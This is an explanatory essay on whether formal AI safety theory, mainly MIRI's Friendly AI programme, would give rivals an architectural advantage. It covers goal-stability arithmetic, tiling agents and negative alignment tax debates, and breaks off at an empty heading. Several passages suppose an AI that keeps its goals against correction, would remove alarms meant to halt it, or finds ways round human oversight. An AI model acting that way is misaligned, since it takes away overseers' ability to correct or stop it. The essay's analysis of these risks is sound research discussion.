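# Could a formal theory of AI safety give an architectural advantage that other AGI developers would adopt?

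## What the claim says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) contrast it with "narrow" AI, which matches people only in particular domains such as chess or arithmetic. In the early 2010s, a small group of researchers worried about how an AGI might go wrong. A powerful enough system could endanger people just by being indifferent to their survival. The group's preferred remedy was a formal safety theory, a mathematical account of what makes an AI system safe that is precise enough to prove things about a design. Most of the work on such a theory took place at the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

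Some of the institute's staff thought the theory would show how to build AGI as well as how to make it safe, and that anyone else building AGI could use the answers. The plainest statement of this view is second-hand. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (Fox and Sotala, 2013), a January post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that staff told Fox the institute's design would have a "decisive implementation advantage". The staff reasoned that "strap-on safety", meaning safety features added to an AI after it is designed, cannot work. Safety research therefore has to deal with architecture, which is the basic structure of an AI system as opposed to the data, training or filters added to it. On this reasoning, its conclusions about architecture would be conclusions about AGI in general, which "some other AGI builder could grab and save themselves a lot of effort".

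Fox and Sotala doubted this because they expected developers who ignored safety to finish first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied under the post that they had caricatured the position. The claim's wording comes from critics, though friendly ones (Sotala later gave MIRI as an affiliation). Parts of the argument also appear in the institute's own papers and in the transcript of an October 2013 meeting, and these mostly match the critics' description.

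### The institute and its rivals

Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. According to its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the institute's mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, and its first listed strategy was to solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI. The term was Yudkowsky's, and the January 2013 version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* says it refers to superintelligent agents that reliably implement human values.

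The institute was tiny for an organisation with such a goal. Karnofsky (2011), who interviewed its staff for the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded spending of about $500,000 a year, and much of the effort went into a fellowship programme, books on rationality and outreach to academics. Technical work became the main focus only around the time of Fox and Sotala's post. Singularity University acquired the institute's annual conference in December 2012, and MIRI (2013) explained that the institute changed its name as part of that deal, to stop people confusing the two organisations. A month later MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announced a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. According to MIRI (2013), the first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, in November 2012, had four participants, two of them from Google.

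Fox and Sotala list three things these people hoped to produce. The first was a decision theory, a rule for choosing actions, that would be reflexively consistent, meaning that an AI that used the rule and then examined it would find no reason to replace it. The second was a formal description of human values, or at least a procedure for determining them. Yudkowsky sketched one such procedure, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought further. The third was a description of the machine itself as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. This third item matters most for the claim, because a rival might be able to build with a theory of the reasoner but could not build with a theory of human values alone.

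Fox and Sotala's example of a very different rival project from the time is OpenCog, an open-source project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They describe OpenCog and similar projects as big, messy systems whose designers deliberately combined several cognitive processes, hoping to exploit their interactions, and gave the systems human-like drives instead of the single hierarchy of goals the institute wanted. Such projects aim at a heuristic AGI, which is assembled from methods that work in practice without a theory that explains or guarantees them. AIXI, at the other extreme, is a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent that no real computer could run in full, although its researchers had built toy versions. The institute's design would have started from formal theory, as AIXI did, and worked towards a system that could run.

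As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are very large neural networks that acquire their abilities through training on enormous amounts of data. A few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the leading ones. AGI development has matched neither the bet on hand-assembled systems like OpenCog nor the bet that a small institute would derive a working AGI from theory before anyone else had one.

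### The claim in five steps

Fox and Sotala give the reasoning in one sentence that combines four separate assertions. The benefit to the world also depends on a fifth, which they don't state.

1. Nobody can make an AI safe by adding safety to it afterwards.
2. Safety research therefore has to settle basic questions of design.
3. The answers help anyone who wants to build an AGI, whether or not they care about safety.
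4. Other developers could take the answers over, and would gain by doing so.
5. What they take over would make their own systems safe.

The opening assertion is nearly as old as the institute. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, already treated benevolence as a question of the "cognitive architecture" an AI needs. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave a fuller reason. They expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code, perhaps a million times in a row, and none of those changes could be allowed to have a catastrophic effect. They did not trust an extra "conscience module" to hold an AI back from what it wanted to do. They wanted to find a design for an AI that prefers to be Friendly, because such an AI would protect its own goals. They compared it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would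 make him want to kill people.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky had to answer how far down the design this reaches. He and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, were meeting three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and now chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei asked Yudkowsky to imagine an AI built from 80 modules stacked like Lego bricks, and to say at what level the system's overall goal starts to matter and why that would be the lowest level. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is an edited transcript.

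Yudkowsky's answer was narrower than the slogan about strap-on safety suggests. He thought parts that only supply beliefs, such as a visual system built by statistical learning, could come from almost anywhere, and said he would be "basically happy" to put one into a Friendly AI. He was strict about the parts that choose policies, especially those that let the system modify itself, because an error there can distort the system's purpose from then on. A safety-first architecture could therefore borrow pieces from an ordinary AI project. He was much more pessimistic about adding such an architecture to an existing system. Steinhardt thought even this was too strict. He saw a sliding scale in which the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development they can add it.

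In the same conversation, Yudkowsky estimated that roughly 10 percent of the work in safety research would go into the rule by which the AI determines what to value. The other 90 percent would go into getting the rest of the AI's design right, so that the rule keeps working while the AI improves itself. If that split is about right, safety researchers spend most of their time on questions that other builders of self-improving AI also face, because a developer with any goal would want the machine to keep pursuing it.

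Whether the answers would help those other builders is a separate question, and one that could be tested at the time. In 2011 Yudkowsky told an audience at the institute's conference that Friendly AI mostly requires "rigorous understanding of AGI rather than Friendly parts per se". That November a critic quoted the remark in an online comment, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, and argued that if the work is mostly about AGI, researchers in AI and machine learning should be able to see its merit, but essentially no academics did. Karnofsky had raised much the same point with staff in February, suggesting that people with unique insights into AGI ought to be able to produce something publishable or saleable along the way, in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation. The lack of such by-products does not refute the claim, because a theory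 can be worthless until it is complete. But it leaves the claim without any early evidence, and the institute's reluctance to publish anything useful made such evidence harder to get.

The argument also has a gap, because a design decision can be fundamental and still be one that nobody else wants. Muehlhauser made this point at the 2013 meeting by comparing Friendly AI with autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about a system's behaviour choose a very different architecture from those who want to solve a problem with as little design effort as possible, and he thought the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI. Researchers now use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with an unsafe equivalent. Muehlhauser's comparison implies a positive tax, whereas the staff who spoke to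 Fox forecast a negative one, in which the architecture makes the safe design cheaper or more capable. The institute's 2010 paper was closer to Muehlhauser's view. In it, Yudkowsky and colleagues feared an arms race won by whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed, a fear that makes sense only if making AI safe slows development.

The argument's starting premise makes adoption by rivals difficult. If safety reaches into the foundations, a developer with a half-built AGI cannot adopt the safe design without rebuilding them. According to a summary of the institute's answers, as its critics understood them, in the comments under Fox and Sotala's post, outreach to other AGI projects is useless because designers would have to scrap what they had invested in and start again with Friendliness as the first consideration. A staff member replied that outreach could work in time, with stronger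 arguments and more research to show. Still, the stronger the case that safety cannot be added later, the more work developers who have already started would have to redo to switch.

The unstated assertion, that developers who borrow the design would also get its safety, is the weakest of the five, for a reason Yudkowsky himself gave. At the 2013 meeting, Amodei suggested that an AI's being safe and its working at all might be correlated. Yudkowsky agreed, but said they were correlated only because an AI has to work in order to be safe. A working AI can still be unsafe, so a rival could take whatever makes the design work and leave the rest. One commenter on the 2013 post described how this might happen. Researchers trying to build a provably Friendly AI may first have to learn how to build an AI that pursues any goal they give it, and then spend much longer working out which goal to give.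 During that time, the commercially valuable part would exist without the part that protects people.

### An advantage to keep or an advantage to share

People who believed in the architectural advantage could either keep it to themselves or share it. A group that keeps it hopes to build the first AGI and make that one safe. It does not need rivals to become safer, because it expects to finish before them, but it does need secrecy and a very large lead. A group that shares the advantage hopes that every developer will adopt the better design out of self-interest. This plan requires no lead, but it works only if developers who adopt the design also get its safety.

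In Fox and Sotala's account, the staff had the first use in mind. They took the fact that another builder "could grab" the design decisions as evidence of the decisions' value, and concluded that the institute would be ahead. The habit of keeping work in-house was old. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) had proposed starting an AI industry, and a note Yudkowsky added after the institute's founding withdrew the idea of open-source development. In 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that they aimed to see a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one, and that publishing knowledge of general use for building AGI "could therefore be dangerous". Fox had heard something similar, that the research might one day yield implementation secrets, and could not see why the institute would want any. Fox thought that if the institute had found safety mechanisms, it should want others to use them.

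A staff member's reply to Fox shows how unsettled the matter was. The staff member wrote that secrecy should be decided case by case, and that a meeting with Yudkowsky and others the following week would consider whether to publish one particular result. On why anyone should expect the institute's design to have a lead, the staff member wrote, "We shouldn't. It probably won't." The staff member proposed building relationships with leading AGI researchers and giving them the institute's work on Friendliness, while taking care with anything hazardous, but warned that Yudkowsky might disagree. This proposal is close to the sharing strategy, and it gives up the advantage that other staff had described to Fox as decisive.

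Nine months later Karnofsky asked both men whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing public goods. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope that MIRI could hand its results to some AGI project thirty years later and make that project's AI safe. The project that used MIRI's results did not have to be in "MIRI's basement", he said, but its members would need to have worked from the start with far more concern for safety than he saw in any AI project of the day. If he was right, the theory would go to developers who were already careful, and it would not make AI safe for those who might have adopted it to build AGI faster or more cheaply.

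## The case that safety research yields better designs

The Singularity Institute and its circle made a theoretical argument that safety research yields better designs. They reasoned that a machine that rewrites itself needs an extremely reliable way of keeping its goals, and that anyone who finds one has learned something about building AI in general. More recently, people who work with present-day neural networks have pointed to techniques that researchers invented for safety and that companies adopted because the techniques also made their products better.

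### A billion changes to one machine

Yudkowsky gave the theoretical argument in his reply under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. An AI that can improve itself will do so many times. Suppose each change independently has the same small probability, p, of distorting the AI's goals. The probability that the goals survive n changes is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. Yudkowsky took n to be a billion.

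| Chance that one change warps the goals | Goals survive a million changes | Goals survive a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 37% | practically never |
| One in a billion | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in 100 billion | 99.999% | 99% |

"Practically never" here means one chance in a number more than 400 digits long. Keeping the total risk over a billion changes to 1 percent would require a risk of at most about one in 100 billion per change. Engineers could not confirm this by testing, because they would need about 300 billion trial changes without a failure.

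Yudkowsky concluded that designers must eliminate the fresh risk, because making it small is not enough. He thought they might manage this because an AI first modifies itself on a computer chip, which behaves so predictably that exact methods could work. Yudkowsky (2008) had taken chip-making as his model in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Engineers cannot patch a chip after selling it, so they use machine-checked proofs to show that the design is correct, and a proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten.

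Some risk would remain, because the designers might start from a false axiom or describe the goals wrongly. If the chance of such an initial mistake is q, the chance of survival becomes (1 − q)(1 − p)^n, which equals 1 − q for any n when p is zero. A 10 percent chance of an initial mistake then leaves a 90 percent chance of success, whether the system changes once or a billion times. Yudkowsky could therefore admit that his approach was "not 100% safe" and still insist on it. He was impatient with developers who would settle for a rough method that seemed to have a 40 percent chance of working, because he thought such people never think the problem through far enough to see that their real chance is close to zero.

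### Why the safety has to sit in the goals

The formula treats a warped goal as permanent, but programmers usually fix bugs in software, and a capable AI could fix its own. Yudkowsky had discussed this in 2001 with the example of a sorting algorithm. If someone replaces an AI's fast algorithm with a slow one, the AI will eventually switch back to a fast one, because fast sorting helps with almost any goal. Goals are different because the AI judges every proposed repair by its current goals, so an AI that has come to want the wrong thing would regard the return of its old goals as damage.

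In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that a feature survives repeated self-modification only if the AI's current goals give it a reason to keep the feature. If programmers add a prohibition that the AI has no reason to want, they will need another to protect it, and then another, a predicament he called the "Adversarial Swamp". The argument therefore places safety in the AI's goals and in the procedure by which it approves changes, rather than in a surrounding layer of controls.

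He applied the same reasoning in 2013 to a proposal for alarms that would halt an AI if it began to behave dangerously, for instance by looking for ways to deceive its programmers. The AI would leave such an alarm in its code only if it preferred being suspended and examined to carrying on in those circumstances. Nobody knew how to write goals with that structure, and he called it a hard open problem. So even a safety device that looks like an add-on depends on the design of the goal system.

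Both quantities in the formula are open to dispute. The risk per change could fall over time, because an AI may become more careful as it becomes more capable. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves with every change, the goals have about a 98 percent chance of surviving an endless series of changes. An AI could also take a risk only when it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by at least as much. Formal proof is therefore not the only way to keep the total risk bounded. But the designers would still have to give the AI a reason to become more careful about its original goals in particular. This makes the argument a weaker case for proofs, though it still describes fairly well where the difficult work lies.

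The figure of a billion changes is an assumption too. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is substantially less likely than most accounts of AI catastrophe suppose. Yudkowsky's own formula suggests one reason for restraint. An AI that cared about its goals, and knew that each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining them, would not rewrite itself a billion times. If people instead train each new model and test it before release, the number of changes is in the tens. Fifty generations with a 1 percent risk each would leave a 60 percent chance of survival, which is terrible, but ordinary testing could improve those odds.

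In 2013, one commenter asked why anyone should let an AI modify itself at all. Another cited competition as the reason not to forbid it, since machines that could improve themselves would overtake one that could not, and its safety would then be worthless.

### What another builder would gain

The formula does not depend on the AI's goals being kind, so any developer of a self-improving AI, good or bad, could use a method that keeps those goals intact. Yudkowsky described his research programme on his website in similarly neutral terms, as a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself "deterministically and precisely", including the part that does the modifying.

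The first substantial paper from this programme, which MIRI announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), is just as neutral about values. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest formal version of this runs into a problem in logic. Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove, and wants to build a successor that does the same. To approve the successor, it has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the AI has to trust its own proof system in the same way. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Any developer whose AI relied on proofs to approve its successors would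 meet this obstacle, whatever the AI was for.

This is the best support the argument gives to the idea that safety research answers questions about AGI in general, but it is limited. Knowing how to keep an AI's goals constant does not tell anyone how to make the AI more intelligent, just as verifying a chip does not tell an engineer how to design a faster one. A rule that allows only provably safe changes also forces the AI to reject every good change that it cannot prove safe. A developer racing to build the first AGI needs a machine that works, and has little immediate use for a guarantee that it will stay safe after many rewrites.

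So a builder who already had a self-improving AI would want the answers. A builder without one would need some other benefit, such as a goal system that was better engineering from the start. The answers would therefore not necessarily let other builders "save themselves a lot of effort", which the institute's staff reportedly believed they would.

### Clean goals as better engineering

Yudkowsky had made that case in 2001, under the heading "Cleanliness is an Advantage". In what he called a clean goal system, an AI wants something only because it predicts that it will help achieve a higher goal, and the chain of reasons ends in Friendliness. He compared this with a system in which desirability spreads by association. If loud noises are desirable and the AI has often observed lightning together with thunder, the associative system comes to desire flashes too. It starts switching its monitor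 on and off, without noticing that this makes no noise. The clean system looks for what causes noise. The structure that lets programmers trace why the AI wants something also keeps the AI from wasting time, and Yudkowsky wrote that it "produces a smarter AI". He also predicted that a well-designed AI with clean goals would never be more than 1 percent slower than an associative one.

He also addressed the worry that an AI with a single top goal would lack useful drives such as curiosity. The programmers could tell the AI that exploring usually fails but brings a huge benefit about once in a thousand tries. If the AI starts out 98 percent confident in this and updates by Bayes' rule, it would still be 90 percent confident after 1,694 failures in a row, and would drop to 10 percent only after 6,086. The AI would explore as persistently as a curious person, without a separate drive that might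 compete with Friendliness.

Yudkowsky hoped that other developers would adopt these ideas. He advised companies that seriously expected their AI to surpass people to add each structural safety feature one step before the AI's further growth required it. The institute planned to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other AI projects. The evangelist would not help build the institute's own AI, and so could sign the other projects' confidentiality agreements. One safety feature made the AI treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence of what those goals should be, so that it would accept corrections. Yudkowsky thought developers could add this feature to any existing AI with explicitly stated goals, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's later view that safety cannot be added afterwards.

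The 2001 text is weaker evidence for an architectural advantage than it first appears, because it compares its design with an AI that flashes its monitor to make thunder. Any competent planner reasons from causes to effects and would avoid that mistake, whether its top goal is profit or Friendliness. The gain comes from the planning, which a rival could copy without adopting Friendliness.

Yudkowsky did not forecast a net saving either. He expected the safety features to take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI, a small positive alignment tax that would give careless rivals no huge advantage. He made an exception for a world where developers had enough computing power to evolve an AI by brute force instead of designing it. He feared that a project that "cheated" on safety would finish first in that world. Modern training is not evolution, but its heavy use of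 computing power is closer to his exception than to his main case.

The text is also a poor guide to what the institute believed in 2012. In 2001 Yudkowsky quoted his own principle that any form of thinking with a provably correct implementation "is too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". The institute's later programme of proofs almost reversed this principle, and Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". The institute kept the belief that a designer who knows why the goal system works will build a better AI than one who does not.

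### Understanding before building

A more general argument is that people who understand a problem solve it faster than people who experiment until something works. One commenter under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* expected this to be true of AGI. Someone replied that clever rivals would do both, understanding what they could and filling the gaps with whatever seemed likely to work.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky advised would-be designers of safety add-ons to isolate one subproblem and find a solution they could know was correct, arguing that only this kind of work builds skill. He predicted that those who succeeded would soon give up on add-ons, because making one would start to look harder than building the surrounding AI themselves. If he was right, safety researchers would end up designing AGI even if they had not planned to.

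The favourite illustration is space travel. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, by Nate Soares, asks readers to imagine a world where people learned to fly before they had a firm grasp of calculus or celestial mechanics. To take passengers safely to the Moon, they would need a rocket that goes up without exploding and also the missing mathematics, which corresponds to the theory MIRI was trying to develop.

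Soares meant the comparison as an argument about safety. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* objected that getting people to the Moon at all would take "pretty much the same work". The critic wrote that rockets had existed since at least the tenth century but were not even really effective as weapons until people had worked out calculus, celestial mechanics and much else. This was intended as a criticism of MIRI, but it comes close to MIRI's own old claim. If building AGI is like reaching the Moon, no developer can do it without the theory, so every developer has a selfish reason to learn it.

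The comparison cannot show that building AGI is like flying to the Moon. A spacecraft that is slightly off course misses its target, whereas AI systems have become steadily more capable although no one can fully explain how a trained network produces its answers. Theory alone would not have produced a Moon rocket either. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, written while its author was at the AI safety company Conjecture, accepts that Newtonian mechanics and the later science of spacecraft orbits were useful, but points to many other problems that engineers had to solve.

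Defenders of this kind of research have also compared it to basic science. Faraday and Maxwell studied electricity and magnetism because the phenomena puzzled them, and their findings proved useful in ways they could not have predicted. On this view, safety theory does not have to address any particular way AI might fail, because a better fundamental understanding protects against failures nobody has thought of and gives engineers a language for stating what a system is guaranteed to do. The comparison makes it plausible that a successful theory would be useful to everyone. But Faraday and Maxwell are famous because they succeeded, so their example is little evidence that a new research programme would succeed, or that it would finish in time.

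One participant in the 2013 discussion acknowledged how little anyone knew. The commenter observed that human beings evolved as a "heuristic soup", which shows that a messy system can pursue goals. A mathematical design might still be a much easier way to get an AI that both runs and has clear goals, or it might be impossible.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also researches alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want them to), made the argument from methods in 2024. *The case for a negative alignment tax* starts from the usual view that the best possible tax is zero, because developers then lose nothing by making their AI safe. AE Studio thought a negative tax, where safety techniques improve the product, would be better still, because it considered the commercial pull towards more powerful AI practically impossible to resist. Developers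 would then have a reason to look for safety techniques, whereas a zero tax only removes their reason to refuse them.

In the best case AE Studio could imagine, researchers would find a technique guaranteed to eliminate existential risk that also raised capabilities so clearly that nobody could compete in building AGI without it. This closely resembles the decisive advantage that Fox heard about from the institute's staff. AE Studio's case also assumes that anyone who adopts the technique gets the safety along with the capability, which the older claim left open.

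AE Studio presented its real examples as early and partial. The main one was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Another was process supervision, which rewards a model for each good step of its reasoning, not just for the final answer. AE Studio credited this technique with the results of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had just released. The model did four times better on one test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI's public documents neither confirmed nor denied that it had trained o1 this way. o1 is therefore weak evidence for process supervision.

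AE Studio was most interested in an idea about architecture. It suspected that the human brain runs what it called prosocial algorithms, which lead people to consider the interests of others. An AI built around such algorithms might cooperate better and so be more useful, and by default it would not want to harm people. AE Studio contrasted this with "bolting on" security to a system whose goals remain unclear. For the same reason, it also favoured agent foundations, the field that includes MIRI's theoretical work. MIRI had long made a similar argument, based on logic rather than neuroscience. Unlike RLHF, however, AE Studio's idea was still a proposal, and the company had no prosocial architecture that outperformed an ordinary one.

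AE Studio also reported a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 percent somewhat or strongly disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. About 65 percent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The respondents had overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work.

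These figures measure attitudes in the field and provide very little evidence about whether a negative tax exists. Both statements are extreme. A researcher who worries a lot about speeding up AGI can still reject a ban on any work with "some probability" of doing so, and two goals can conflict badly without being mutually exclusive. With about 100 respondents, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points even if the sample were random, and in its post AE Studio does not describe how it found the respondents or how many people declined. People on grants may also think differently from the staff of AI companies, who would decide whether to adopt a technique.

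### Clean energy and ten examples

In February 2025 AE Studio recast the argument for policymakers in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*. Solar power cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and costs less than $0.30 today. The conservative Texas city of Georgetown chose renewable energy in 2015 because it was cheaper and its price was more stable. AE Studio expected aligned AI to follow a similar path, from a costly duty to the obvious commercial choice.

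The company listed ten recent papers in support. In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong solutions to maths problems rather than copy correct ones. With about 50,000 examples and an hour of training, it matched models trained on far more data. In another, a small add-on model called Aligner corrected a larger model's answers and made them more helpful, harmless and honest.

Some of the other examples suit the argument less well. One paper shows how to recover abilities that a model loses in RLHF by averaging the model's weights from before and after the training. This reduces a positive alignment tax. Another paper has a model generate, combine and refine candidate answers until it finds a good plan. This work is hard to distinguish from ordinary capabilities research.

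All ten papers keep the basic structure of the underlying network and add training, prompts, extra models or adjustments made while the model runs. Aligner works without any change to the model it corrects, so it is nearly the "strap-on safety" that the institute's staff considered hopeless. If these methods do make AI safer and better, they support the institute's hope that developers will adopt safety out of self-interest, but they undercut the institute's reasoning for it.

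AE Studio did not expect every technique to have a negative tax. It thought methods like the ten were highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligent AI, and it acknowledged that more capable models could find new ways round human oversight. It also asked governments to offer computing credits, grants and preferential contracts to firms that adopted the best alignment methods. The request fits the solar analogy, since solar power needed decades of public support before it could compete on price, but it also implies that self-interest was not yet enough to make firms adopt these methods.

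### Objections to the negative tax

The commenters under *The case for a negative alignment tax* mostly accepted that alignment and capabilities can advance together, but several doubted that this amounts to a negative tax. Seth Herd, who works on the alignment of AI agents built from language models, argued that people were confusing a technique with its uses. His example was an agent that predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have it check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only the first, so the ethical check adds a small positive tax even though the technique as a whole improves the agent. He thought the same was true of RLHF. He doubted that a model would become less capable if a company told its raters to reward only helpfulness rather than harmlessness as well, and thought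 it would probably become more capable.

AE Studio replied by distinguishing techniques that a developer can use for either safety or capability from those that inherently improve both. It put RLHF in the second group because RLHF accounts for so much of the difference between a raw language model and a usable assistant. Herd's test seems fairer, because a developer choosing a design can compare the safe version with the same technique stripped of its safety purpose, rather than with a raw model. The alignment tax is negative in the sense that matters to rivals only if the stripped version performs worse.

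Another commenter similarly argued that if a company knows a cheaper way to get the same improvement, spending on alignment still costs it something, however useful the result. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities. That is possible, but it would have to be shown for each technique separately.

A further objection was that alignment research might make AI more useful on average and still leave a safe AGI much harder to build than a dangerous one. Suppose safe AGI would take 100 units of effort and dangerous AGI 50. If alignment research cuts both by a fifth, to 80 and 40, every developer benefits, but dangerous AGI still comes first, and sooner than it otherwise would. AE Studio agreed that useful by-products were not enough. It wanted techniques so powerful that developers who cared only about capability would move from unsafe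 designs to safe ones. This was a goal for researchers, and none of the examples offered came close to meeting it.

One commenter argued from first principles that safety must eventually reduce performance, because an agent that pursues only goal A will do better at A than one that must also serve goal B. The authors replied that designers should build concern for others into the agent's own goals, so that it has no outside demand to satisfy, and suggested that many social skills may depend on such concern. This removes the conflict inside the agent, but a company that cares only about A may still prefer an agent that pursues nothing else.

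A more sympathetic commenter doubted that architecture was the right focus, arguing that training data shapes an AI's values far more than its architecture does. Developers already want large sets of artificial training data to improve their models, so selfish companies might accept data that also teaches human values, even if it offers no architectural advantage.

In the discussion of its 2025 article, AE Studio was asked whether its whole case assumed that nobody would build an unaligned superintelligence soon. The company replied that it hoped there was enough time but did not know, and that given this uncertainty it was better for alignment to advance more than it otherwise would. A commenter agreed that this would be true if the date of superintelligence did not depend on the research, but pointed out that it does, because a safety technique that makes AI more capable also brings that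 date closer.

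## The case that unconstrained developers get there first

Fox and Sotala worried mainly that the institute's plan would take too long. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, they described the plan as developing the perfect theory and then using it to build a safe, working AGI before anyone else built one. They granted that the institute led in Friendliness research, since hardly anyone else worked on it, but saw no reason to expect it to lead in building AGI as well.

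### From a finished theory to a working machine

The first argument is that a team willing to accept imperfect methods can move faster. It can use every method a theory-led team can use, plus many that the theory-led team rejects because it cannot prove them safe. The less demanding team's fastest route to AGI is therefore at least as fast as the theory-led team's.

This reasoning is about the quickest route that exists, but a team also has to find that route. If nearly all designs are dead ends, a theory that rules them out saves time. Fox and Sotala suspected that the institute's staff held a similar view, assuming that other projects followed hopelessly misguided principles and would succeed only when hardware allowed "crude near-brute-force methods". One commenter replied that the speed objection needed evidence too, because neither approach had come close to a self-improving AI.

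Fox and Sotala then supposed that the institute had finished its theory. The theory would describe an ideal reasoner, but most of the engineering would remain, and it would involve many rules of thumb and compromises. AIXI's researchers, similarly, had to depart from their mathematics to get even toy versions running. This limits how much effort a rival could save by adopting the theory. If basic design makes up a fifth of the work of building an AGI, then perfect answers to every design question shorten the job by at most a fifth. The institute staff's argument depended on that share being large, and nobody had measured it.

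The compromises also weaken the safety guarantee. A proof about an idealised design does not cover the altered version that engineers run, and the proof may contain a mistake. A cryptography researcher in the comments recalled a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it. Another commenter worried that a single flipped bit in memory might change the AI's goals. A defender of the institute answered that programmers can prove real programs correct, at great expense, and could keep an AI's initial code simple enough for this.

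Fox and Sotala concluded that even a provably Friendly design would need the same kind of stopgap protections as a heuristic AGI. Yudkowsky accepted such protections as a fallback, but only as a possible way to discover that an approach was failing while its designers could still abandon it. He thought designers would be committing suicide if they instead corrected the fault and declared the AI back on track.

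### Ten percent against sixteen

Fox and Sotala put rough numbers on the choice. Suppose the institute has a 10 percent chance of achieving complete safety. Suppose a more modest programme has a 40 percent chance of producing safety measures for heuristic AGI, and that those measures work 40 percent of the time. The chances of a good outcome are then:

- formal theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- modest measures: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

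On these figures the modest programme wins. Yudkowsky's rejoinder was that measures of this kind really work about 0 percent of the time. If he was right, the modest programme scores 0.40 × 0, which is zero, and even a very poor chance of a complete theory beats it. The ranking depends on how well the modest measures really work:

| How often the modest measures work | Chance of a good outcome | Against 10% for the theory |
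|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | better |
| 30% | 12% | slightly better |
| 25% | 10% | equal |
| 10% | 4% | worse |
| 1% | 0.4% | far worse |

The comparison is useful even if the two sides disagree on the true figure. Someone unsure whether it is 40 percent or zero should prefer the theory if they give Yudkowsky more than a 37.5 percent chance of being right, because the average then falls below 25 percent. Fox and Sotala themselves warned that when people say "99 percent" from intuition, they really mean about 70. If heuristic AGI has a 70 percent chance of disaster instead of 99, its chance of being safe is at most 30 percent, and the modest programme comes out slightly ahead, by 12 to 10.

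The 10 percent figure for the theory is just as uncertain. If it leaves out the risk of finishing too late, and the institute has only an even chance of finishing in time, the figure drops to 5 percent and the modest measures need to work only one time in eight to match it. Fox and Sotala also pointed out that projects like OpenCog would go ahead whatever the institute did, so even a weak safety measure for them was better than none.

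Fox and Sotala wanted people to pursue both programmes at once. If the two were independent and did not compete for staff or money, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.84, or about 24 percent. This holds only if the world survives the failure of whichever programme finishes first. They admitted that if an AGI were certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation, pure theory would be the right choice even if it was unlikely to succeed. They hoped for a slower start, in which people could use early heuristic AGIs to test safety ideas or help develop them. A critic in the comments thought a slow start would help very little, because nobody can debug a machine without knowing precisely what it should do.

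So the disagreement about safety measures was partly about how fast AI would improve once it reached human level, which the arithmetic cannot determine.

### The institute's concession

The institute conceded almost at once that its design probably would not be ahead. The staff member who told Fox this was probably Muehlhauser. He had been similarly frank in 2012 about Karnofsky's long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. After reviewing a draft, he agreed that the complaints were generally either correct or ones that the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

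The staff member's fallback was to influence whoever led the field 10 to 40 years later, since the people working on AGI in 2013 probably would not build it. Another commenter proposed beating faster rivals by doing the really hard work long before anyone else had an incentive to. Fox saw no sign that this was happening. The institute was very small, and other organisations could quickly outgrow it with moderate funding. Other organisations did outgrow it, with far more funding than that.

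The concession removes the "decisive implementation advantage" but leaves open the weaker claim that a theory that arrives late could still improve other people's designs. Later critics questioned that claim too.

### The bitter lesson

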